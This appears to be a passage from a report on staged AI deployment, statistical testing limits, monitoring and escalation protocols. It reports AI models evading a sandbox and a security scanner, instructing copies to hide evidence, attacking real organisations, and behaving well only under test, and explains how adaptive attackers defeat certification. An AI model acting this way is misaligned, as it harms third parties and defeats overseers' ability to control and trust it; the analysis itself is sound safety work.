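Unlike a thousand patients, who each have a different body, a thousand runs of a model share the same weights, and usually the same instructions, agent software and test environment. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, warns that counting results by episode doesn't make the episodes independent, and that correlated actions within an episode don't count as extra trials.

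If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two runs, n runs are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between runs is only 0.01, a thousand runs give as much information as 91 independent ones, and no number of runs can give more than 100 independent ones would. This applies when the evaluator wants to generalise beyond what the runs have in common. A thousand runs can measure one version of a model in one environment quite precisely, but they are close to a single observation about the next version or a different environment. The remedy is to vary what the runs share, for example by testing several training checkpoints in several agent programs.

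Shared faults also change how much harm can occur at a given average rate. Suppose 100,000 people use a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm event. If the events are independent, there will usually be between 4 and 17 of them. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that makes every copy fail together. The average is again 10, but the outcome is almost always zero and occasionally 100,000. An evaluator who sees no harm events can't tell which of the two cases applies.

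Copies can also influence one another, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did. OpenAI sampled GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on similar hacking problems and found that 43% contained speculation about other agents and about contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

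### Attackers who look for the weak point

The harm rate in a random sample estimates how often ordinary users, who come across a model's faults by accident, will encounter harm. If a model is safe for 999 equally common kinds of request and always causes harm on the thousandth, a random request causes harm 0.1% of the time, and a thousand random test runs have a 37% chance of missing the fault. But an attacker who finds the fault succeeds every time and can tell others about it.

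An attacker who can keep trying can succeed even against a model that resists nearly every attack. Indirect prompt injection places instructions meant to mislead an agent in outside material such as a web page. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 of them against Astra for an even chance of success. On a set of 1,810 harder attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

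OpenAI reports a measure of jailbreak resistance that is better suited to this threat. The attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model counts as safe only if it withstands all of them. An escalation rule for attacks should use this measure, allow at least as many attempts as a real attacker would have, and let the attackers learn from each answer.

### What testing before release can't guarantee

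In an October 2026 paper, Singh examines how much harm remains possible after a system has passed a valid statistical test. The evaluator watches a series of episodes, each with or without a harm event, and issues a certificate once the evidence is good enough. Nobody can revoke the certificate, and nobody inspects the system afterwards. The attacker knows when the certificate has been issued and can alter the system's inputs, such as a tool's replies.

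Such an attacker does best to wait. Until the certificate arrives, the attacked system produces exactly the same pattern of results as an unattacked one, so it passes at the same moment and with the same probability. Afterwards the attacker can interfere in every episode. Singh proves that this strategy achieves:

expected harm events after certification = v × E[(n − S₀)₊]

Here v is the chance of a harm event while the attacker is active, n is the total number of episodes, S₀ is the episode at which an unattacked system passes, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Earlier passes therefore leave more time for harm. Postponing the decision until the end of the test doesn't help if the certificate then permits H further episodes. If an unattacked system has a harm rate of p and passes with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the attacker can still cause this much extra harm:

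extra harm events ≥ H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

For 1,000 episodes, with v at 50%, p at 1% and a 95% chance of passing, that comes to about 466 extra events. The result holds for any statistical test, including one that adapts to the results or makes secret random choices. A stricter test requires more episodes but doesn't change the bound. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out a harm rate one percentage point above the reference would take about 23,000 episodes instead of the 40 available, and an attacker who waits would still pass.

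Singh's evaluator uses the same kind of running score as the time-uniform bound described earlier. The mathematics is sound, but it requires an unsafe system's chance of harm to stay at or above the limit during the test, and the waiting attacker violates that condition.

The proof assumes an attacker with perfect control, so Singh also ran simulations. In one, an agent handling banking tasks passed all 48 of its assessments. Singh then continued each one twice, with and without the attacker. The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with the attacker active and in none of 191 without it.

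Hiding the end of the test gave only partial protection. In another experiment, a language model playing the attacker received hints, correct 80% of the time, about whether the test was still running. On average, it put the chance that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. Attackers with these hints caused about 0.7 more violations per eight tasks than attackers with random hints. This increase is less certain than the change in belief, because assuming the least favourable values for the missing results reduces it to 0.28, which is compatible with no effect.

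### Live monitoring

The theorem depends on an irrevocable certificate and no later inspection, so the way to avoid its result is to keep monitoring the system and keep the power to stop it. Singh's monitor reverses the running score, so it rises with each harm event and falls with each clean task. When the score passes a set limit, the system stops permanently. The monitor compares the results with many possible harm rates at once, because an attacker can stay just below an alarm tuned to a single rate.

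Singh tested it in 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, against an attacker who knew the rule and could see the current score. Violations fell from 12.00 per deployment to 3.81. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments and raised no false alarm in 48 others without an active attack.

Much of the reduction in violations came from the system carrying out fewer tasks, an average of 12.21 instead of 24.00. At the original rate of one violation every two tasks, that alone would have lowered the count to about 6.1. The rest of the reduction came from the violation rate per task falling from 50% to 31%. The lost work is a drawback for a developer, but an acceptable one when the system is under attack.

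The monitor also guarantees a limit on the number of harm events above a tolerated rate, whatever the attacker does. With a tolerated rate of 16.8%, as in the banking simulation, and a 5% chance of a false alarm, Singh's formula allows at most about 22 excess events in 100 tasks and 260 in 10,000. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so as a share of tasks, it falls from 22% to 2.6%.

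This protection requires a trustworthy record of harm events and a stop before anything irreversible happens. Both are easier to achieve in a simulation than in practice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. A monitor that counts verified outcomes, as Singh's does, depends less on a model's written reasoning, but someone must be able to verify those outcomes.

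### Whether small steps still help

Escalating in small steps works against a danger that grows with exposure and gives early signs, but an attacker who plans ahead can deliberately avoid causing harm at the lower levels. Suppose that a developer allows 10 tasks, then 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, and that the first 1,110 tasks cause no harm. By the rule of three, the developer would expect at most about 27 harm events at the last level. An attacker who has waited for that level and succeeds half the time would cause 5,000. The harmless early levels would also have made the developer more willing to allow the last one.

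Even so, each step limits how much damage any one failure can do, regardless of the test results. If each agent can take one harmful action a minute and staff need 30 minutes to stop it, 10 agents can take at most 300 harmful actions and 1,000 agents at most 30,000. An attacker who strikes early is held to the smaller limit, while one who waits gives up earlier opportunities and risks someone repairing the weakness in the meantime. Real attackers also plan imperfectly. Some of the language models that played the attacker in Singh's experiments miscounted results or forgot that the system had already passed.

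Clean results at lower levels do not prove that an adaptive opponent will behave well at the next one, but keeping levels small limits the loss if it attacks. A developer who expects such an opponent should therefore size each level so that the loss from an attack starting there would be bearable, however clean the earlier results. This rule works only if the damage from a single action is limited. It offers no protection where one action is enough for a catastrophe, such as an agent copying a dangerous model to a computer outside the developer's control.

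## Widening access in stages

Releasing a model continues the escalation, but people outside the company also share the risk. A release can pass through five levels of access: staff, selected partners, restricted public access, general access and released weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers). With restricted public access, anyone can use the model, but safeguards block its most dangerous functions for everyone except approved users.

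### Which steps a developer can undo

| Level of access | Can the developer withdraw access? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Yes, almost at once | Anything the model has sent or changed outside the company |
| Selected partners | Yes, by cancelling their credentials | What partners have learned and the tools they have built |
| Restricted public access | Yes, by closing accounts or tightening safeguards | Every answer that users have saved |
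| General access | Yes, but many people and businesses may depend on the model | The same, on a larger scale and with dangerous answers included |
| Released weights | No | Every copy of the model |

By November 2026, OpenAI could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. But cutting off access doesn't retrieve what has already left the company, so even the first four levels are only partly reversible.

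In 2019 OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in four stages: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The size grew by factors of about 2.9, 2.2 and 1.9, so the proportional increases shrank, as they do in many drug trials. In May OpenAI also published text from all four versions so that others could learn to detect it. Everyone had access from the start, and the model became stronger with each release. OpenAI could have stopped after any version but could not have recalled one it had released. Developers now more often keep the weights private and give the same model to successively larger groups.

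### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed.

In one failure, OpenAI had a model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to submit its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

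OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from an Anthropic model. The leaked idea was a harmless training technique, but OpenAI could not have recalled a leaked hacking method either.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a check on single actions could miss the purpose of the sequence.

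OpenAI paused staff access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. In one, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited staff access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards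 in the following weeks.

The replay is good evidence that OpenAI had improved its defences against the known failures, but weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. Even 20 replays without a serious miss would leave a miss rate of up to 14% possible, at 95% confidence. A replay also doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so a replay without incident may not test the safeguards at all. When the monitor pauses a session, the user, who usually wants the task finished, decides whether to continue.

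The contest submission happened during an internal evaluation, so testing was itself a level of exposure. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring at that time focused on staff use and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. It had not yet used what it learned from staff use to protect all of its tests.

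### Astra

Astra went from a first warning to broad release in 27 days.

| Date in 2026 | Finding or event | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Pause some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Test results were too strong to rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | Halt Astra work that did not meet new security controls, and monitor all agent uses of the model |
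| 18 August | Some work met the new controls | Announce the training pause, and hold the largest planned run while smaller runs continued |
| 28 August | New requirements for the large run were in place | Restart the large run |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold | Declare the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | | Release Astra broadly, with its strongest hacking functions restricted |

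OpenAI acted because it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on whoever says that the next step is safe, as the Royal Statistical Society wants in drug trials. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

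Accounts of the pause differ. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had found Astra to be Critical, but OpenAI's post that day said only that Astra might be. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Its September account says that the two-week pause followed the break-in and was used to strengthen the training systems.

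As evidence for the Critical rating, OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also escaped from a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

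The evidence for the safeguards is less conclusive. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving other safeguards to stop the remaining 8.5%. In a test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did, but Astra attacked outside targets in the AI Security Institute's test described earlier. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its system card that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

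OpenAI also widened internal access in stages. An Astra model had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent.

At launch, access to Astra varied by function. The public got the model with safeguards, while a small group of testers got its advanced hacking abilities. Members of the Daybreak Blue programme were next in line. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the programme removes safeguards that can block legitimate defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that some defenders have to wait and that false alarms can stop long tasks unrelated to security.

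### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview would go only to selected organisations, to help them find and repair flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally and intended to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model. The software developer Willison (2026) called the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.

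About 50 partners had access at first. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said that general access would require safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. In October it opened three tiers of access to its most capable models, including a successor to Mythos Preview, for qualifying security professionals.

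The June announcement justifies the expansion by its benefits to defenders. It doesn't report whether any partner had misused or leaked the model, the events an escalation rule would count. Even if none of the first 50 had, the rate could still have been as high as 6%, or about nine of the 150 new partners. The true rate was probably much lower because partners were carefully selected, but results from the first 50 couldn't show that.

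The limited release also differed in purpose from a drug trial's observation window. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. How long such a head start lasts depends on competitors' progress rather than on how long harm takes to appear.

### How the cases compare with a formal design

The table shows what the companies' accounts say about the elements that a formal design fixes before the first exposure.

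| Element | Long-running model | Astra | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Limited staff use came first, with no sizes given | Restricted staff use, then wider staff use, then public release with some functions held back | Selected partners came first, with no sizes set for later groups |
| Harm events | OpenAI identified the failures during use | The framework defined dangerous capability, but OpenAI published no limit on harm events in use | No count or limit |
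| Observation window | None given | None given | A public report within 90 days, but no decision tied to it |
| Decision rule | A judgment after the replay | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Strong safeguards before general access, with no numerical test |

Astra comes closest because the Preparedness Framework already defined the Critical level and required safeguards during development, and OpenAI followed that rule. But the framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently", and the company was planning to rewrite the framework while applying it. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

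In its September post, OpenAI says that it restarted the large training run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but it doesn't say what it had learned about alignment from the smaller runs. An outsider therefore can't tell which result would have kept the large run on hold, which a rule fixed in advance would have made clear.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. That makes sense for repairs, because it is hard to predict how long they will take. But it requires a published standard, or a company under commercial pressure can call any delay long enough. In late September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Such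 a document could state in advance which results would stop the run.

### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers need to start with limited, monitored use and learn from it. Its experience with its long-running model supports this, because staff use revealed failures that the tests had missed. That experience is much weaker support for learning through public release, since OpenAI found and repaired these failures before the public had access.

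Rare failures are the best reason to use deployment as a test. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 1% chance of showing it. With 300,000 monitored staff tasks, the chance is 95%, and the behaviour occurs about three times on average. Ten million public tasks would almost certainly reveal it too, but the behaviour would occur about 100 times. The developer should therefore look for a failure at the lowest level of access where it is likely to appear.

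Some failures can't appear while only staff and trusted partners use a model. Few of these people are criminals, so their use is a poor guide to how often strangers will try to misuse it. Paid red-teamers can provide some of the missing evidence, but some will come only from public access.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also argued that people should start using AI agents early, to get a feel for what the world will be like as agents become more capable. This argument supports releasing useful systems while they are still weak, but not releasing a dangerous ability before its safeguards work.

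### Whether the public has agreed

In 2023, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi responded to Altman in The Hill with *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He called gradual release "utterly empty as a safety measure", because releasing a product repeatedly doesn't fix its known faults. He compared it to a drug company selling a drug with known safety problems so that people could get used to it. Drug companies must first test their products on volunteers who have given informed consent, and he wanted the same requirement for AI.

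OpenAI's experience with its long-running model answers part of this criticism. Gradual access can improve safety if the developer watches for failures, stops when it finds them and fixes them before continuing. Drug regulators also rely on monitoring after approval, as Mizrahi acknowledges. But they require evidence of safety and effectiveness before general sale, so the comparison supports gradual release only if evidence from each stage must justify moving to the next.

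Better monitoring doesn't resolve the objection about consent. Mizrahi's main examples are harms to users, such as depression and anxiety, and a trial with informed volunteers could test for those. But the trial would still lack consent from outsiders such as Hugging Face or a hospital, which can't opt out of being attacked by someone else's AI agent.

Since it is impossible to get consent from everyone at risk, the realistic substitute is a public decision about how much risk is acceptable. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, argue that engineers and their managers should not make this moral judgment alone. In older industries, engineers and managers can often look up a limit in a standard that lawmakers have approved. No such limit exists for the newest AI models, and as of August 2026 the US federal review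 of models was still voluntary and its details were unpublished.

Developers can reply that delay also imposes risks without consent. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, the flaws its partners found would have stayed unfixed for longer, and attackers with other models might have found them first. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but it doesn't justify general access, which would help attackers as well.

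### When each release is a small advance

Another objection is that staging is usually unnecessary. If a new model is only slightly more capable than those already available, releasing it to everyone adds little risk. Staging also has little benefit if the developer has already found the model's dangerous abilities, left a margin for error and built safeguards that resist misuse.

Staging is more valuable when earlier tests miss more. If the tests catch 90% of serious faults and a limited release catches 80% of the rest, the limited release keeps 8% of all serious faults from reaching the public. If the tests catch only half, that figure rises to 40%. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that tests designed for older models can miss a lot when a new model works differently.

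Small advances also add up, as the earlier example of five releases with 1.5-fold uplift showed. Near a dangerous threshold, even a small gain can make an attack possible. The objection is reasonable for a routine update to a model with well-understood abilities, but it doesn't fit Astra or Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities far exceeded those of their predecessors. A developer could skip stages when a new model stays within limits the developer has already tested, and use them whenever a test result or a new way of working falls outside those limits.

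### What economic models say about pace

Economists have studied how fast to adopt a technology that might be dangerous. Their answers depend mainly on whether society learns about the danger by waiting or by using the technology, and on whether it can reverse its decisions.

#### Learning by waiting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but could cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors may be unable to give it up. Society learns about the danger at a rate that doesn't depend on how widely people use the technology.

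Suppose that the initial chance that the technology is dangerous is q, and that a dangerous technology would reveal itself at a rate of r per year. After t years without a disaster:

chance that it is dangerous = q × e⁻ʳᵗ ÷ (q × e⁻ʳᵗ + 1 − q)

If q is 20% and r is 0.5, the chance falls to 13% after one year and 5% after three. Waiting therefore has value because society can learn more before it depends on the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows.

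They also find that faster technical progress can justify slower adoption if the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's benefits. Waiting then gives up modest gains now to avoid depending early on a technology that could do much more damage later. Firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt too quickly, and a uniform rule across sectors usually can't fully correct this. Restricting Astra's hacking functions more tightly than its other uses fits that conclusion.

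The assumption that developers can learn about a model's dangers just by waiting is doubtful for AI. They can learn about some dangers this way, because outside researchers publish new attacks and other companies have accidents. But they can't learn how a model behaves over a month of work if nobody uses it. If evidence comes only from use, waiting delays both the model's benefits and the discovery of its dangers.

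#### Learning by waiting and by using

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to expand a technology, and expansion can't be reversed. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or lose less from harm than society does.

The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given only what it knows, and caps the firm at that level for the current period. It revises the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case result across all the kinds of private knowledge and preferences that their model allows. If the number of levels is finite, it is also the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

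The theorem supports a cap on each stage that depends on results, rather than a fixed timetable. It also covers cases where safety work takes time and a dangerous technology becomes safe at a rate that may fall as its use expands. Anthropic's head start for defenders follows similar reasoning.

But the theorem doesn't supply the cap. A regulator needs its own estimate of the danger and of what each expansion would reveal, and it must be able to enforce the cap. If developers keep most of their test results private, the regulator would have to set the cap with little evidence. The assumption that expansion is irreversible fits released weights well. It is too pessimistic for hosted models, because a developer can withdraw access to them, so the case for expanding their access slowly is somewhat weaker.

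#### Catastrophes that arrive late

In *Catastrophes, Delays, and Learning* (2020), Matti Liski and François Salanié study a catastrophe that is triggered when exposure crosses an unknown threshold but occurs only after a random delay. Each new level of exposure may cross the threshold, so if the latest increases are recent, the absence of harm is weak evidence that they were safe.

Suppose each new level of access has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold if no earlier level has, and the catastrophe follows six months later on average, with the same chance of arriving in any month. Two developers each take six steps and see no harm. One waits a month after every step and the other waits six months.

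| Wait after each step | Chance that the six steps cross the threshold | Chance that a catastrophe is already on its way, given no harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 26% | 17% |
| Six months | 26% | 3% |

Going slowly gives the developer more time to see the result of one step before taking the next, as a staggered start would have done in the fialuridine trial, but it doesn't make any step less likely to cross the threshold. The extra time helps if a higher level would make the catastrophe worse, or if an early sign would let people prevent it. Otherwise, slower steps only postpone the harm.

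A developer that has expanded access quickly should pause long enough to see the effects of its recent steps. Under the assumption of a single threshold, a developer with a reckless past might seem to have less reason for caution, because further steps add no danger if the catastrophe is already on its way. That reasoning is unsafe for AI, because a model can cause many separate harms and wider access can add to each. Help with a weapon might take years to cause harm, and no commercial release is likely to wait that long, so the developer has to keep the model's ability to give such help behind safeguards it has tested in other ways.

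## A worked protocol with numbers

The example protocol below uses invented levels, limits and event rates. Suppose a developer wants to know how many tools and permissions it can give a new agent before the agent starts trying to exceed them.

### Five levels and one rule

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read files in a sealed test environment |
| 2 | Also write files and run programs there |
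| 3 | Also install software from an approved list |
| 4 | Also log in to other machines on a simulated company network, with an ordinary account |
| 5 | Also use an administrator account on that network |

The software around the model enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes Microsoft similarly moving control of its Azure SRE Agent into the surrounding software.

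The precursor event is a blocked unauthorised action: the agent tries something beyond its permissions and the environment stops it. The evaluator follows four rules:

1. Start each run with a fresh copy of the agent and a fresh environment, and end the run at the first blocked action.
2. Do up to 59 runs at each level.
3. Go up if none of the 59 has an event. Otherwise stop for good and accept the level below.
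4. End the whole test at once if the agent takes an unauthorised action that nothing blocks.

The fourth rule is needed because a count of blocked actions can leave out much of what an agent did. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent on a real system that escalated in similar steps over nine minutes. When an installation stalled, the agent forced it through and overwrote a registry. It then installed a program system-wide, tried to set up authentication, and finally attempted an administrator-level installation, which was the only step the system's permissions blocked. Anthropic examined three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and found that the filters it uses to block dangerous actions in some products would have stopped two of the three.

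### What a pass means

The number 59 comes from a formula that manufacturers use to choose sample sizes. Quality Digest explains that 59 samples without a failure give 95% confidence that a process is at least 95% reliable. At the same confidence level, 59 agent runs without an event put the upper bound on the event rate at about 5%.

| True event rate | Chance of passing one level |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
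| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

The protocol is good at rejecting bad levels, but it often rejects good ones too. An agent whose event rate is 1% at every level, one fifth of the limit, would pass all five levels only 5% of the time.

Because the evaluator stops for good at the first failure, the 5% limit on the chance of error applies to the whole ladder. An agent can clear a level where its rate is 5% or more only if it first passes the lowest such level, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Separate bounds for five levels would need a stricter standard at each one to keep the same overall limit. The evaluator can also check the results after every run without weakening the guarantee, since an early check can only lead to a failure.

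The guarantee weakens if the runs are too similar. If the evaluator writes six tasks, runs each about ten times, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.1, the 59 runs provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. The upper bound is then roughly 9%.

A pass also limits only the rate per run, so the risk can still add up over many runs. For tasks with several steps, the risk depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task in which the agent failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts at single steps in use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The number falls to only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume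 that the agent is no better at any step in use than it was in the test.

### A slowly rising rate

Suppose the true event rates at the five levels are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. Level 4 is the highest acceptable level, but the agent reaches it in only about 12% of tests and passes it in about 1%. The protocol stops at level 1 in 26% of tests, at level 2 in 33% and at level 3 in 29%.

This mistake is serious if the developer wants to deploy a useful agent, because the agent will usually end up with far fewer permissions than it could safely have. It matters less in a test of dangerous capabilities, although stopping early leaves the developer knowing little about levels 4 and 5.

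### A sudden jump

Now suppose the rate is 0.1% at levels 1 to 3 and 20% at level 4. The agent reaches level 4 about 84% of the time (0.943³), with no sign of the jump in the earlier results.

Once at level 4, the agent has only about two chances in a million of passing. The amount of harm depends on how many runs the evaluator starts before looking at the results. If all 59 start at once, they produce about 12 events on average. If the evaluator does one run at a time and stops at the first event, there is at most one, and it comes after about five runs on average. Both methods pass and fail the same agents.

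The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, divided among seven models, with internet access and some safety filters turned off. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

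If the Mythos 5 runs had been independent and AISI had done them one at a time, the first event would have come after about five runs. But doing runs one at a time limits harm only if someone notices the event before the next run starts. The agents' behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July and then stopped every run within about an hour. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The protocol ends each run at the first unauthorised action because the ten runs contained 19 separate ones.

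### A model that behaves well only when tested

Suppose a third agent recognises every test and never attempts an unauthorised action during one. It passes all five levels with 295 clean runs, whatever it would do in real use.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why such a record is worthless as evidence. A clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that a safe model is more likely to produce it than an unsafe one. Here the chance of 295 clean runs is 100% for both. An evaluator who initially put the probability that the agent was dangerous at 10% should therefore leave it at 10%, even after ten times as many runs.

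Imperfect recognition leaves the protocol some power. If the agent attempts an unauthorised action in 20% of the runs that it doesn't recognise as tests, the result depends on how many it does recognise:

- If it recognises 90% of the runs, the recorded rate is 2%, and it passes all five levels about 0.3% of the time.
- If it recognises 99%, the recorded rate is 0.2%, and it passes all five about 55% of the time.

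Kaur recommends a positive control, which here would mean running a model known to attempt unauthorised actions through the same protocol. If that model passes too, the protocol can't detect that behaviour. If it fails, the evidence is still limited, because the control may be worse than the new agent at recognising tests.

A simulation can also overestimate the danger. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better on a real network, but assuming so would be risky. During the real incident, Mythos 5 also kept stating that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package that 15 real systems installed.

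### Allowing some events

An interval rule like those used in drug trials would tolerate a few events. If the target rate is 5%, and 3% and 7% count as clearly low and clearly high, the rule's boundaries are 3.9% and 5.9%. After 59 runs, the evaluator moves up a level if there were two events or fewer, stays if there were three, and moves down if there were four or more. If tools and permissions were separate scales, the evaluator could follow *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs*, which applies the same boundaries to pairs of drugs and raises the dose of only one drug at a time.

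The table uses the slowly rising rates again. In this simplified comparison, the evaluator ends the test the first time the interval rule does not call for escalation.

| Highest level passed | True event rate there | No events allowed | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26% | under 1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 33% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 29% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 11% | 36% |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 43% |
| 5 | 8% | under 0.01% | 7% |

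The interval rule finds the highest acceptable level far more often, but in 7% of tests it also passes level 5, which is too risky. The full rule would add runs at a level with three events and could return to a level it had left.

With the sudden jump, the interval rule almost always reaches level 4, compared with 84% of the time when no events are allowed. It then rejects level 4 in all but about one test in 4,000. An evaluator doing one run at a time can stop at the fourth event, because the decision to go down is then certain. The cap on harm at that level therefore rises from one event to four. At this rate, four events usually take about 20 runs, which is enough evidence to close level 4 permanently.

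The interval rule is designed to find a level where about 5% of runs have an event, so it moves up 43% of the time when the true rate is exactly 5%. The original rule moves up only with strong evidence that the rate is below 5%. Two events in 59 runs don't provide that evidence, because the upper bound on the rate is then about 10%.

More runs can let agents with low event rates pass more often without weakening the original rule's guarantee. With 124 runs per level and up to two events allowed, an agent with a 5% event rate still passes only 5% of the time, while an agent with a 1% rate passes 87% of the time, up from 55% under the original rule.

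### What caution costs in calendar time

Each run in the incidents that Anthropic examined lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The table assumes 10-hour runs and an agent that passes all five levels, which requires 295 runs. Runs start together in batches, with a 24-hour wait after each batch. Anthropic introduced a review of the same length before letting agents work more widely inside the company, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

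| Runs started together | Average events at a level with a 20% rate | Days for five levels, no waiting | Days with a 24-hour wait after each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 123 | 418 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 13 | 43 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, then 28 | 1.4 | 13 | 43 |
| 59 | 11.8 | 2 | 7 |

Batch size is the most direct limit on harm, because the number of events before the next decision can't exceed the number of runs in the batch. Doing one run at a time gives the most protection, but it takes four months without waiting and more than a year with it.

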